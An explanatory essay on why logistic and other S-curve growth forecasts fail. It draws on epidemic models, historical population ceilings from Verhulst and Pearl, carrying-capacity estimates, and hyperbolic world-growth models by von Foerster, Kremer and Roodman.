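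Modis's forecast for the cumulative number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He replied that this was within the error he should have expected for data with 10% uncertainty, and that his critics had overlooked that point. His arithmetic was right, but if an 18% miss after ten years is within the expected error for a series that grows by only a few laureates a year, the curve is not very useful for forecasting the next decade.

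*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), the paper that followed the forum post on sigmoids, sets a stricter condition than the rule of thumb. It finds that logistic and similar curves often fit past data well but predict the future poorly, unless the data cover the whole range from before the inflection point to after it.

### Epidemics before the peak

Epidemics make a good test because the outcome is known within weeks. Castro and colleagues added a lockdown to a standard model in which susceptible people catch a disease and then recover or die. Each day, some susceptible people enter confinement and some confined people leave it.

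As long as only a small part of the population has caught the disease, the growth rate of active cases in this model decays exponentially towards a new constant value. The curve would be exactly a Gompertz if that value were zero, but nothing in the model makes it zero. Under a strict enough lockdown it is negative, and cases peak and then fall. Under a weaker one it is positive, and cases keep growing at the new, slower rate until there are too few people left to infect. With the median values from the Spanish fit, growth slows from about 40% a day to about 2% a day and stays there.

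The curve bends whether a peak is coming or growth is only slowing, so the bend does not show which will happen. Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, about two and a half weeks after schools closed, and it matched the past well. Of the parameter values compatible with the data, 26% led to a peak and 74% led to slower but continuing growth. The actual peak came around 18 April. The government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, and the fit described the rules in force before then, so the forecast did not simply fail. Still, the curve could not have shown in late March whether the peak was three weeks away.

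Most of the uncertainty would have remained even with perfect data. Castro and colleagues also generated complete, noise-free data from the model itself, using parameter values for which the lockdown fails. The fit to the growing phase still produced a wide range of possible futures, and in 3% of them the lockdown succeeded. Three exact readings can determine a simple curve, as in the Gompertz example, but a fitting procedure has to allow for some scatter because nobody could tell that a real series was exact. Even after the peak, when the fits looked much tighter, estimates of when Spain would fall below 1,000 cases spanned about three months.

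Gompertz and logistic curves cannot represent growth that slows and then continues at a steady rate. Elitzur's objection to the logistic, that it assumes a limit in advance, therefore applies to epidemic forecasts too.

*Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* fitted a Richards curve to early US case counts and estimated a final epidemic size of 1,760,569 cases, with 99% of the growth over by mid-July 2020. The paper includes a warning that predictions from limited early data are often futile. By the end of 2022, the United States had recorded more than 100 million cases. No choice of curve would have made this forecast accurate, because the later waves came from new variants and changes in behaviour that the spring data could not reflect.

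### An exponential or a badly dated S-curve

Because the ceiling is so uncertain, a forecaster might prefer to leave it out and extend the exponential. Participants in an online forum argued over this in 2025. One side objected that exponential forecasts always turn out wrong eventually, because nothing grows forever, and that a model that leaves out the end of growth is incomplete. When told that an exponential isn't meant to describe the distant future, they answered that an investor who never considers a crash still loses money in one. They argued that a rough guess at the ceiling, with a wide range around it, would at least give the curve the right shape.

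Defenders of the exponential treated it as a local model. Physicists similarly treat a spring's force as proportional to its stretch, which is accurate for small stretches but fails long before the spring breaks. On this view, a fitted S-curve mostly reflects how an arbitrary form of slowdown happens to match noise in the data. The fit also tends to place the present near the midpoint of growth. If growth is really only 1% of the way to its ceiling, the fitted ceiling will be far too low and the predicted slowdown far too early.

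The three populations show that the choice of curve matters more the further ahead one forecasts. Suppose the true curve has a c of 1.5%, but one forecaster uses 3% and another assumes no slowdown. After ten years both forecasts are about 2% off, the S-curve too low and the exponential too high. After 40 years the S-curve is 18% too low and the exponential 35% too high, and after a century the exponential is more than four times the true value. But if growth had continued at 3% for those 40 years, the exponential would have been right and the S-curve 39% too low. The exponential is simpler and loses little accuracy over a short horizon. For longer forecasts it is safe only for someone with a reason to think that growth will not slow, and it is more honest to give a range of S-curves than a single curve of either kind.

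Forecasters have often expected growth to level off sooner than it did. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post mainly about AI, gives the example of solar power, where successive official forecasts expected installations to level off but deployment kept growing at the same rate. The post recommends understanding the process behind a trend or, failing that, assuming the trend will last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, a seven-year-old trend has an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two.

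The rule avoids placing the bend at the present by default, but it can go badly wrong. World population growth had been speeding up, with interruptions, for about 12,000 years when the growth rate peaked in 1963. In 1960, the rule would have given about a one in 4,000 chance of a turn within three years.

### What narrows the estimate

An independent estimate of the ceiling helps the most, because the forecaster can then calculate the speed of decay from K, as c = g / ln(K/N), instead of calculating K from c. The logarithm shrinks the effect of an error in K, whereas an error in c was previously in an exponent. In the example with a c of 2%, a forecaster who knew the starting size and growth rate but put the ceiling at 538, 20% above the true 448, would predict 236 for year 40 instead of 228.

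An epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, and *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* suggests estimating the level at which it stops from the number of people each patient infects at the start. If that number is 3, and if people mix at random, new infections begin to decline once two thirds of the population is immune. The post then suggests drawing the exponential and guessing how far the real curve will lag behind it. A hard upper bound is less useful than a ceiling, though, because growth can stop below it. Every household could own a given gadget, but perhaps only 60% will ever want one.

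Without outside information, the forecaster has to wait for data that cover more of the slowdown. If the observer of the 2% population takes readings in years 0, 50 and 100 rather than 0, 5 and 10, a 1% error in the last reading moves the estimated ceiling only to 437 or 460, instead of to 237 or 27,000. The longer record includes both sides of the inflection point, which came in year 20. Having readings past that point is not enough, though. The population with a c of 3% is already at its inflection point in year 0, yet the same 1% error in a ten-year record puts its estimated ceiling anywhere from 193 to 779, when the true ceiling is 272.

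Measuring whatever causes the slowing can also help. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads, how quickly patients recover and how many people are still susceptible does not have to infer the slowdown from a slight bend in the case numbers. For a lockdown, Castro and colleagues suggest using mobile phone locations to estimate how many people comply. They also warn against putting such a measurement straight into a simple model, because the model's constants reflect the effects of everything it leaves out and may not equal the quantities they are named after.

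A measured cause can also change. Modis told clients that his forecasts held under "natural circumstances", meaning that the kinds of events in the historical record would continue. A rival's new product would not upset the curve if rivals had been launching products all along, but a nuclear war would. By the same reasoning, an invention or a change in family size would also upset it if it were unlike anything in the years the forecaster had fitted.

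## Population forecasts with fixed and moving ceilings

### Verhulst's ceilings for Belgium

Verhulst estimated his first ceiling for Belgium by fitting a logistic curve exactly through only three population figures: 3.63 million in 1815, 4.25 million in 1830 and 4.80 million in 1845. The curve has a maximum growth rate of 2.6% a year and levels off at 6.6 million, according to Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?* Lowering the 1845 figure by 1% would have reduced the ceiling to 5.9 million, and raising it by 1% would have increased it to 7.8 million.

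*Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997) translates Verhulst's reasoning, which began with land. Where good land is plentiful, a population grows at a constant rate, as the United States did between 1790 and 1840, when it slightly more than doubled every 25 years. Once people occupy all the good land, growth slows. Verhulst saw that it could slow in infinitely many ways, and he chose the simplest assumption, that the growth rate falls in proportion to the number of people added.

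In 1847 Verhulst instead assumed that the absolute increase falls in a straight line as the population grows. The resulting curve passes through the same three Belgian population figures as his earlier one, so the data gave no reason to prefer either. But the new curve levels off at 9.4 million, more than 40% above the earlier ceiling.

Belgium's population passed 6.6 million around 1900 and 9.4 million in the mid-1960s, and it is now nearly 12 million. Verhulst had once abandoned the work because the data were inadequate, and he published it in 1838 only because the statistician Adolphe Quetelet invited him to. According to Nautilus, Verhulst doubted the forecast and Quetelet criticized it. Verhulst died in 1849, aged 44, according to MacTutor's *Pierre François Verhulst*, and his equation was forgotten for some seventy years.

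### Pearl and Reed's curve for the United States

In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University independently arrived at the same equation. They reasoned that people in a thinly settled country have large families and urge friends abroad to join them, and that both tendencies weaken as the country fills up. They also conceded, in a passage that Shulman reprints, that fitting a curve to data cannot by itself demonstrate the law behind it. Feller later made a similar point against the logistic.

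Pearl and Reed fitted a logistic curve to the censuses from 1790 to 1910. It has a ceiling of 197.27 million and an inflection point in 1914, so the data stopped just before the curve reached half its ceiling. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, compared it with the next three censuses and then fitted a second curve to all sixteen. The table compares both curves, in millions, with the census counts in Macmillan's *Population Growth, 1630–2010*.

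| Year | Census | Curve fitted to 1790–1910 | Curve fitted to 1790–1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 105.7 | 107.4 | 106.1 |
| 1930 | 122.8 | 122.4 | 120.1 |
| 1940 | 131.7 | 136.3 | 132.8 |
| 1950 | 150.7 | 148.7 | 143.8 |
| 1960 | 179.3 | 159.2 | 153.0 |
| 1970 | 203.3 | 167.9 | 160.4 |
| 2000 | 281.4 | 184.7 | 174.3 |
| Ceiling | | 197.3 | 184.0 |

The forecast was very good for twenty years, at 1.6% too high in 1920 and 0.3% too low in 1930. The 1940 forecast was nearly 4% too high, because the population had grown by only 7.2% during the Depression decade. The second curve took this slow growth into account and fitted the whole record better, with a typical error of 0.9 million against 1.4 million for the first curve, but its forecast for every later census was worse.

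The population grew by 19% during the 1950s, or 1.8% a year, up from about 0.7% a year in the 1930s. The British statistician Udny Yule had pointed out in a 1925 address, which Shulman excerpts, that a population whose growth rate keeps rising cannot be on a single logistic curve.

The US population passed 184 million in the early 1960s and 197 million, the 1920 ceiling, in about 1967. Nautilus rounds that ceiling to 200 million and says the population passed it in 1968. The 2020 census counted 331 million people, two thirds more than the 1920 ceiling.

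Pearl's ceilings for the world fared worse. He first put the limit at 2 billion, which the world reached by 1930 (Quaker Earthcare Witness, *Considering Limits to Human Population Size*, 2019). In the 1930s, when the population was about 2.1 billion, Time's *Flattened Population* reported a new forecast that it would level off at 2.6 billion some 160 years later. The population passed 2.6 billion in the early 1950s, less than twenty years after the forecast, and is now above 8 billion. Time listed contraception and later marriage first among the causes of levelling, so Pearl's world ceiling depended on more than how many people the land could feed.

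### Whether a new cycle rescues the theory

Pearl and Reed had always said that a population would stay on its curve only if no "cataclysmic alteration" of its circumstances took place. In the 1940 article, Pearl and colleagues restated this as a basic postulate that there must be no serious change in conditions, whether climatic, geological, biological, economic or social. If conditions did change seriously, the forecaster should calculate a new logistic curve. They could not yet say whether 1940 marked such a change. They hoped to decide in 1950, but Pearl died five days before the article appeared.

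The postulate is reasonable, and Modis attached a similar condition to his forecasts. The problem is how Pearl and colleagues proposed to detect a change in conditions. They took the agreement of the 1920 and 1930 censuses with the curve as evidence that conditions had not changed, and they planned to judge the 1940 count by whether the next census returned to the curve. No census can count against the theory if any count that departs from the curve can be taken as a sign of a new cycle.

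American history before 1910 makes the defence harder to accept. Between 1790 and 1910 the country more than tripled its territory, fought a civil war and industrialised. *The Population of the United States, 1790-1920* reports that fertility was falling from at least 1800 and that more than 33 million immigrants arrived. Net migration accounted for about a third of population growth in the two decades before the First World War. Yet one logistic curve runs smoothly through this whole period. If none of these changes started a new cycle, it is hard to see why the baby boom after 1945 should have.

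The defence becomes testable if someone can identify the change without looking at the population curve. Yule suggested that a population might pass to a faster cycle when an agricultural country starts to develop industry, and historians can date industrialisation from records of output and employment. Even then, the logistic could describe only the period between two such changes. Pearl and Reed had wanted a law that would give at least a rough idea of the population a thousand years ahead, but a curve whose ceiling lasts only until the next important invention cannot give one.

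### Ceilings that rise in steps

Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel (1996), in *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model*, included a shifting limit in their description of population growth. They argued that the logistic curve suits most animals because the size of their niche stays constant. Bacteria that acquire an enzyme for digesting another ingredient of their broth begin a new logistic curve, and humans constantly do the equivalent by inventing things.

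For England they added two logistic curves. One is centred on 1540 and levels off at 5 million, which they regard as the limit set by medieval technology. The other is centred on 1892 and adds 48 million. Japan is a clearer case because it largely shut out Western technology until the 1860s and then adopted it eagerly. Its population had levelled off at about 33 million, and a second curve, centred on 1950, adds 103 million. The apparent limit rose about tenfold in England and fourfold in Japan.

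The combined ceilings were 53 million for England and 136 million for Japan. England reached 53 million in about 2011, even without counting Wales, and grew to 56.5 million by 2021, partly through immigration. Japan's population peaked below its ceiling, at about 128 million around 2010, and has since fallen by several million. The two-step curves summarise centuries of history well, but their second ceilings were no more reliable than Verhulst's.

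For the United States, Marchetti and colleagues combined four curves, each matched to a long period of economic expansion. They then drew one larger logistic through the midpoints of the four, which gave a limit of around 390 million in about 2100. They called this "acrobatic" and admitted that other combinations fitted equally well. They concluded that for a toolmaking species "the limits to numbers keep shifting", and thought this was probably what most confounds long-run forecasts.

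They also fitted logistics to the causes of population change instead of the total. In Finland, births per woman fell from 4.95 to 1.55 along a logistic curve centred on 1926, interrupted by a baby boom that they fitted separately. But they could not tell from the curve whether fertility would next rise or fall. They did estimate a limit for life expectancy, of about 85 years for women and 80 for men, barring genetic engineering. Women in Japan now live to about 87 on average, so this ceiling has moved too. Forecasts based on assumed births and deaths had also been wrong. In 1951 the UN expected between 3.0 and 3.6 billion people in 1980, but there were 4.45 billion.

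Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying capacity*, replaced the sum of curves with a single equation in which K itself rises along a logistic curve as people invent and adopt technologies that lift the limit:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K(t))

They reanalysed England and Japan, each with one change of limit, and concluded that the two cases appeared to verify the model. The equation improves on adding two curves together because it describes how a population responds to a higher ceiling. Suppose r is 4% and the ceiling jumps from 1,000 to 2,000. The growth rate of a population of 900 rises from 0.4% a year to 2.2%, which would be easy to notice. The growth rate of a population of 100 rises only from 3.6% to 3.8%, which would be too small a change to detect given the errors in most censuses.

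If a population's ceiling moves early, its growth may therefore never show a plateau. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* (2025) attributes this idea to Pearl and Reed, who suggested that a population could pass from one logistic to the next long before the first one flattened. England and Japan are good examples of a moving ceiling because their populations did level off for a time. Where there was no plateau, the only evidence for an earlier ceiling is the fitted curve.

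### Cohen's equations

Meyer and Ausubel's ceiling rises on its own schedule, whatever the population does. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, tied the ceiling to the population in a 1995 article in *Science*. Miller, in *Population growth and the earth's human carrying capacity*, sets out the equations:

dP/dt = rP(K − P)

dK/dt = c dP/dt

P is the population and K is the number of people the Earth can support at that moment. K − P is the number of vacant places, and the growth rate is r times that number. In the ordinary logistic, r is multiplied by the vacant share of the ceiling instead. The constant c is the number of places each additional person creates. Cohen named it after Condorcet, the French mathematician who expected human ingenuity to solve the problems of growing populations.

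The second equation says that K rises by c for every person added. If the population and ceiling start at P₀ and K₀, then K = K₀ + c(P − P₀), and the growth rate becomes

r[(K₀ − P₀) − (1 − c)(P − P₀)]

Each new person takes one place and creates c places, so the number of vacancies falls by 1 − c. If c is below 1, the vacancies eventually run out, and the population levels off at P₀ + (K₀ − P₀)/(1 − c). If c is exactly 1, the number of vacancies never changes and growth is exponential. If c is above 1, the number of vacancies grows with the population, so the growth rate keeps rising and the modeled population reaches infinity at a finite date, as in hyperbolic growth.

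The table gives an example with a starting population of 100, a starting ceiling of 200 and an initial growth rate of 2% a year.

| c | After 50 years | After 100 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 158 | 166 | levels off at 167 |
| 0 | 176 | 196 | levels off at 200 |
| 0.5 | 207 | 273 | levels off at 300 |
| 0.9 | 254 | 522 | levels off at 1,100 |
| 1 | 272 | 739 | exponential growth |
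| 1.1 | 294 | 1,378 | infinite in year 128 |

When c is negative, each additional person destroys some of the Earth's capacity, for instance by exhausting soil. Grinnell College, which offers students a calculator for the equations, considers a value between 0 and 1 the most realistic. It suggests that c could rise above 1 if, for example, doctors cure diseases better in larger teams. After 50 years, the populations with c at 0.9 and 1.1 differ by only 16%, although only the first will level off.

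If c is constant and below 1, population data alone cannot reveal a moving ceiling. The growth rate falls in a straight line as the population rises, so the population follows an ordinary logistic curve. The row with c at 0.5 is identical, year by year, to a logistic with a fixed ceiling of 300 and a maximum growth rate of 3%, although the Earth in that example could support only 200 people at the start. A forecaster who fitted the curve would find the right final population, but reading 300 as the carrying capacity would overestimate the initial capacity by 50%. Only a separate measurement of K could reveal the mistake.

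A constant c cannot describe the historical record, in which the world's population growth rate rose for centuries and then fell. Cohen therefore set c equal to L/P, with L at 3.7 billion, so that c shrinks as the population P grows. At 252 million people, where the simulation starts, each new person raises the ceiling by nearly fifteen people. At 3.7 billion each raises it by one person, and at 7.4 billion by half a person. The growth rate rises until the population reaches L and falls afterwards.

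There were about 3.7 billion people in 1970, close to when the growth rate peaked, so the choice of L builds the observed turning point into the model. When solved in continuous time with Miller's values, the equations level off at about 15.5 billion people, and their growth rate peaks at about 1% a year, less than half the 2.1% that Cohen reported for the late 1960s. The model reproduces the broad rise over two thousand years much better than it reproduces the rapid growth of the twentieth century.

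Stutz (2014), in *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth*, raised two further objections. First, capacity in Cohen's model is never lost once gained, so a growing population cannot wear out its land. Stutz added a loss of capacity from consumption, which rises faster than the population and can make c negative. Second, Cohen's r is far too small to represent human reproduction. Part of the discrepancy comes from the units, but converting r to the ordinary logistic form still gives only about 0.04% a year at the start, compared with a biological maximum that Stutz puts between 1% and 10%. The population in this model is extremely slow to grow into spare capacity, so the expansion of the ceiling determines nearly all the growth. This may fairly describe societies in which marriage customs and access to land kept families small, but it assumes much of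 what we want to explain.

### Estimates of the Earth's capacity

If K cannot be estimated from population data, one can try to estimate it from land, water and food. The Dutch microscopist Antonie van Leeuwenhoek made the first such estimate in 1679, at most 13.4 billion people. In *How Many People Can the Earth Support?*, Cohen (2017) counted at least ninety more since then, ranging from less than one billion to more than a billion billion billion. The estimates show no upward or downward trend and have become more scattered over time, whereas estimates of a constant of nature should converge as methods improve.

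Van den Bergh and Rietveld's *Reconsidering the Limits to World Population* (2004) combined 69 studies containing 94 estimates of how many people the Earth can support. Population Connection's *What Is the Carrying Capacity of Earth?* gives their range as 500 million to one sextillion (a 1 followed by 21 zeros). The central estimate was 7.7 billion. The world passed that in about 2019, so either the estimate was too low or the present population cannot last. Van den Bergh and Rietveld had already noted that population projections for 2050 exceeded several of their combined estimates.

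Many estimates of the population ceiling divide the largest possible harvest by the smallest acceptable diet, and both depend on people's choices. Cohen gives annual cereal production as about 2.5 billion tonnes, enough to meet the energy needs of 10 to 12 billion people. But in 2015–16 people ate only 43% of it directly, enough for 4 to 5 billion, while 36% went to animals and 21% mainly to industry. The number of people the same fields can feed therefore varies more than twofold with how the grain is used. The biologist Edward O. Wilson's estimate of about ten billion, which Population Connection quotes, likewise applies only if everyone is a vegetarian.

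Assumptions about technology matter far more. Wikenigma's *Human population limits* quotes a modelling study from St Olaf College and the University of Oregon, which treated the whole planet as a managed ecosystem of plants and people. The model supported more than 200 billion people with technology that already works, and tens of trillions with ideal technology. This difference of a hundredfold or more comes entirely from the assumed technology. The modellers did not present either number as desirable. At the low end, Bradshaw and colleagues estimate 2.5 billion, counting only the people that renewable resources can sustain.

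Cohen concludes from the scatter that carrying capacity is a "specious metaphor" that comes from managing deer and cattle, which do not choose what to eat or how to produce it. In Rockefeller University's *In the News* he describes the estimates as "political numbers, not scientific numbers". He is right that no single number exists until someone specifies the technology, the diet and how long the arrangement must last, but once those are fixed the question has a definite answer, even if it is hard to calculate. A low answer under present technology would still be worth knowing. A stronger objection to using these numbers as ceilings for a growth curve is that population often grows fastest in the poorest countries, where food is scarcest, and slowest in rich ones, where a lack of food is not what slows it.

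### The price of a moving ceiling

A logistic curve has three constants. Meyer and Ausubel's version has six, because its moving ceiling needs a starting level, a final level, a speed and a date. Marchetti and colleagues' four-curve description of the United States population has twelve constants, though the country had held only 21 censuses when they published it. *Global population* (2024) discusses a model of world population by Lehman and colleagues that joins successive logistics and requires 36 pairs of coefficients.

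Adding constants always improves the fit to past data, so a better fit is weak evidence that the ceiling moved. Marchetti and colleagues made this complaint about earlier researchers, who had devised increasingly complicated logistics until ordinary polynomials would have worked as well. The method Marchetti and colleagues used is open to the same criticism, because the researcher chooses the number of steps and the method has no rule for when to stop adding them.

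Moving ceilings cause the most trouble in forecasting. A fixed ceiling gives a definite prediction, so by 1970 everyone could see that Pearl was wrong. With a moving ceiling, the forecaster also has to predict the next rise. England and Japan provide one rise each, with midpoints 352 and 413 years after those of the previous curves, which is hardly enough to establish a rule. A forecaster who assumes no further rise does no better than one with a fixed ceiling, while allowing for a rise of unknown size at an unknown date makes the model compatible with almost any future population.

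If the ceiling, K, were measured independently, the model would have fewer constants to adjust and could fail a test. For example, if K depended on crop yields and farmed area, a researcher could calculate it each year from agricultural records and check whether population growth sped up after K rose and slowed as the population approached it. A forecaster would still have to predict future yields.

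## Why growth sped up for thousands of years

For most of history, until the early 1960s, the world population's percentage growth rate rose as the population got larger. This is the strongest evidence against describing the long run with a single logistic or Gompertz curve. Raising the curve's ceiling once would speed up growth only for a while.

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Kremer compiled population estimates going back a million years. The table shows some of them, with the average growth rate from each estimate to the next. The last column gives 0.52% a year for every billion people alive, the slope Kremer got by regressing growth on population.

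| Year | Population (millions) | Growth rate | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45% | 0.38% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The full record is less smooth than this selection. Population growth stopped between 200 and 400, the population shrank in the century of the Black Death, and growth stopped again between 1600 and 1650, when the Thirty Years' War devastated central Europe and the Ming dynasty fell. Still, between 10,000 BCE and the 1960s both the population and its growth rate rose several hundredfold.

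### The formula that reached infinity in 2026

André de Cailleux had noticed the pattern by 1951, as Taagepera (2014) records in *A world population growth model*, but a 1960 article in *Science* made it famous. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that crowding slows the growth of animals because they compete. People can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity is in effect a single player in a game against nature. More people might then make a stronger coalition, and the growth rate would rise with numbers. They fitted a formula of this kind to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ:

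N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the date in years. The exponent is so close to 1 that the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population, which is the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth. The typical error was about 7%. At t = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the denominator is zero and the formula gives an infinite population.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Record (billions) |
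|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, judged the formula right until the 1990s. This is true of its totals, but its growth rates were wrong earlier. In the 1960s the population grew by 2.0% a year, compared with 1.6% in the formula, so it pulled ahead of the formula's total. In the 1980s it grew by 1.8% a year, compared with 2.4% in the formula. The formula's total caught up in the mid-1990s and was nearly right for a few years around then, though its growth rate was far too high. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the divergence to the late 1970s.

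The exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. When it arrived, Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster's article gave a margin of five and a half years either way. Cohen also said that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The formula does not account for this, but the article did propose cutting the average family to just over two children, possibly through laws and heavy taxes. More than 8 billion people were alive on the day, and many governments were worrying about low birth rates.

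Von Foerster and colleagues also ran the formula backwards for fun. It gives a population of 200,000 a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

### Kremer's derivation

Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that larger populations grow faster. Kremer derived this from two assumptions about technology.

The first is that technology determines how many people can live. Suppose total output is Y = AN^α, where A is the level of technology, N is the population, and α lies between 0 and 1. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Output per person is then AN^(α−1), which falls as the population grows. People multiply when output per person is above some subsistence level y and die off when it is below, so the population settles at

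N = (A/y)^(1/(1−α))

If α is 2/3, the exponent is 3, and doubling technology multiplies the population by eight. For small changes, the population's percentage growth is 1/(1−α) times that of technology, or three times here.

The second assumption is that a larger population invents more. Each person's chance of having a useful idea doesn't depend on the size of the population, and an idea, unlike a plough, can be used by any number of people at once. The growth rate of technology is therefore gN, where the constant g measures inventiveness per person.

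Putting the two together gives

growth rate of N = gN/(1−α)

Writing k for g/(1−α) and multiplying by N gives the absolute increase:

dN/dt = kN²

Dividing both sides by N² shows that 1/N falls by k every year, so 1/N reaches zero, and N becomes infinite, at a definite date. That date is 1/(kN) years away, or 1 divided by the current growth rate, so a population growing at 2% would become infinite in 50 years. Kremer's slope of 0.52% per billion people is an estimate of k. With α at 2/3, it implies that a billion people improve technology by about 0.17% a year. The inverse of k is 191 billion, close to the 179 billion in von Foerster's formula.

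The argument applies to populations that share ideas, even slowly. Kremer points out that Belgium is richer than Zaire, despite having far fewer people, because it can use what the rest of the world has invented.

### Regions cut off by the sea

World totals cannot show that larger populations caused growth to speed up, because population and elapsed time rose together. Kremer looked for populations of different sizes that had been separate for the same length of time. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice at the end of the last ice age raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several regions. These regions had almost no contact until about 1500. If more people invent more, the largest region should have made the most technological progress by then.

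| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island, which has about 680 square kilometres of land, died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. If population made no difference, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

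This is better evidence than the world totals, because all the regions had roughly the same number of years, so elapsed time cannot explain why they differed. But there are only five regions, and a large continent also has more climates and more plants and animals to domesticate. The model also fits the numbers only loosely. To reach the Old World's density by 1500, k would have to be more than six times the slope from the world data, and even then the model gives the Americas 0.06 people per square kilometre instead of 0.36. Kremer suggests that the estimate for 10,000 BCE may be too low, and that Africa south of the Sahara had too little contact with Eurasia to count as part of one region. With both changes, the model gives the Americas about 0.2.

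### Roodman's random histories

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) applied the idea to the world's economic output since 10,000 BCE, which rises from $1.6 billion a year (4 million people at $400 each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. Most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so the early part of this series mainly reflects population and adds little independent evidence about ancient growth.

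In Roodman's model the growth rate rises with output, and random shocks push output up or down. A plague makes the economy smaller, which also slows its later growth. Roodman fitted the model to the historical record and simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one, output reaches infinity by 3000 BCE, and in others it has not by 5000 CE. When the simulations start from 2019, the median date at which output reaches infinity is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The model puts the chance that it never does at 1 in 10⁶⁹. The technical version, Roodman (2026), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives the same 2047 date.

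The odds of 1 in 10⁶⁹ assume that the equation is right, but Roodman's own check suggests that it is not quite. Roodman refitted the model to the data up to each date and ranked the next observed figure against the model's simulated values. If the model were right, these rankings should scatter evenly between 0 and 100%. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 ranked above the 90th percentile, and the four figures since 1990 all ranked low. So growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the model predicted from earlier data, and recent growth has been slower.

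Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the equation omits something that matters at very large sizes. When he extended a related model to include natural resources that production uses up, output rose steeply and then collapsed.

### A few exponential eras

The run of surprises in the nineteenth century could mean that growth jumped to a new rate instead of accelerating all along. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson proposed that history consists of three eras, hunting, farming and industry, each with exponential growth at its own rate. Ben Garfinkel called this the neatest alternative to hyperbolic growth in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* The essay tests the claim that the economic growth rate rose in proportion to output from the start of farming until the twentieth century.

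Overlapping eras of growth can look like feedback from size to growth. Suppose a farming economy grows at 0.07% a year alongside an industrial one that grows at 2%. The combined economy grows at 0.09% a year when industry makes up 1% of it, 1.0% when industry makes up half, and 1.8% when industry makes up nine tenths. Its growth rate rises with its size throughout, although size doesn't affect the growth rate of either part.

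Kremer's figures for the farming centuries fit Hanson's account fairly well. Population grew by an average of 0.07% a year from 5000 BCE to year 1 and 0.06% a year from year 1 to 1500, although the population was several times larger in the second period. Kremer uses the same estimates but compares different periods, and finds that growth sped up from 0.037% a year between 10,000 BCE and year 1 to 0.073% between year 1 and 1600. Because the result depends so much on the choice of dates, the estimates are weak evidence for steady acceleration before 1500.

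Hanson's account led him to expect another jump within a century, to an economy that doubles in days or weeks. Roodman noted in the comments on Garfinkel's essay that the era after that could begin within days, so a series of eras can also end in a singularity.

### Guessed populations and separate regimes

Kremer's main source estimates the world's population in 4000 BCE at 7 million, but another source he reprints estimates it at 86.5 million. Kremer argues that errors in the estimates don't explain his finding that growth rose with population. Random errors should hide this relationship rather than create it, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast, which pairs small populations with high growth rates. Ancient growth rates were also tiny on any estimate, so even a large proportional error in them is small in absolute terms. Three other sets of estimates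 also show growth rising with population.

These replies are good, but the one about tiny growth rates has a drawback. Points crowded near zero on both axes barely affect the slope, so they can't be used to test it, and the last few centuries mostly determine the slope. When Kremer added the data one period at a time without adjusting for the length of each period, the relationship lost statistical significance as the Roman empire declined, and again after the Black Death and the Mongol conquests. It was significant after 1500, apart from the half-century to 1650. With the adjustment, which is the better method, it held at all times after 4000 BCE.

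Garfinkel objected that Kremer's main regressions show only that growth has increased, which everyone knew. Roodman thought this went too far, because Kremer also checked whether the errors looked random. He added that Garfinkel was mainly attacking the claim that the growth rate is exactly proportional to size, when any rise with size leads to infinity if it continues. He estimates that doubling the economy raises its growth rate by a bit under half. Roodman is right about the mathematics, but Garfinkel also doubted that one equation with fixed constants held for 12,000 years. Roodman partly conceded this point, accepting that growth may have accelerated in episodes.

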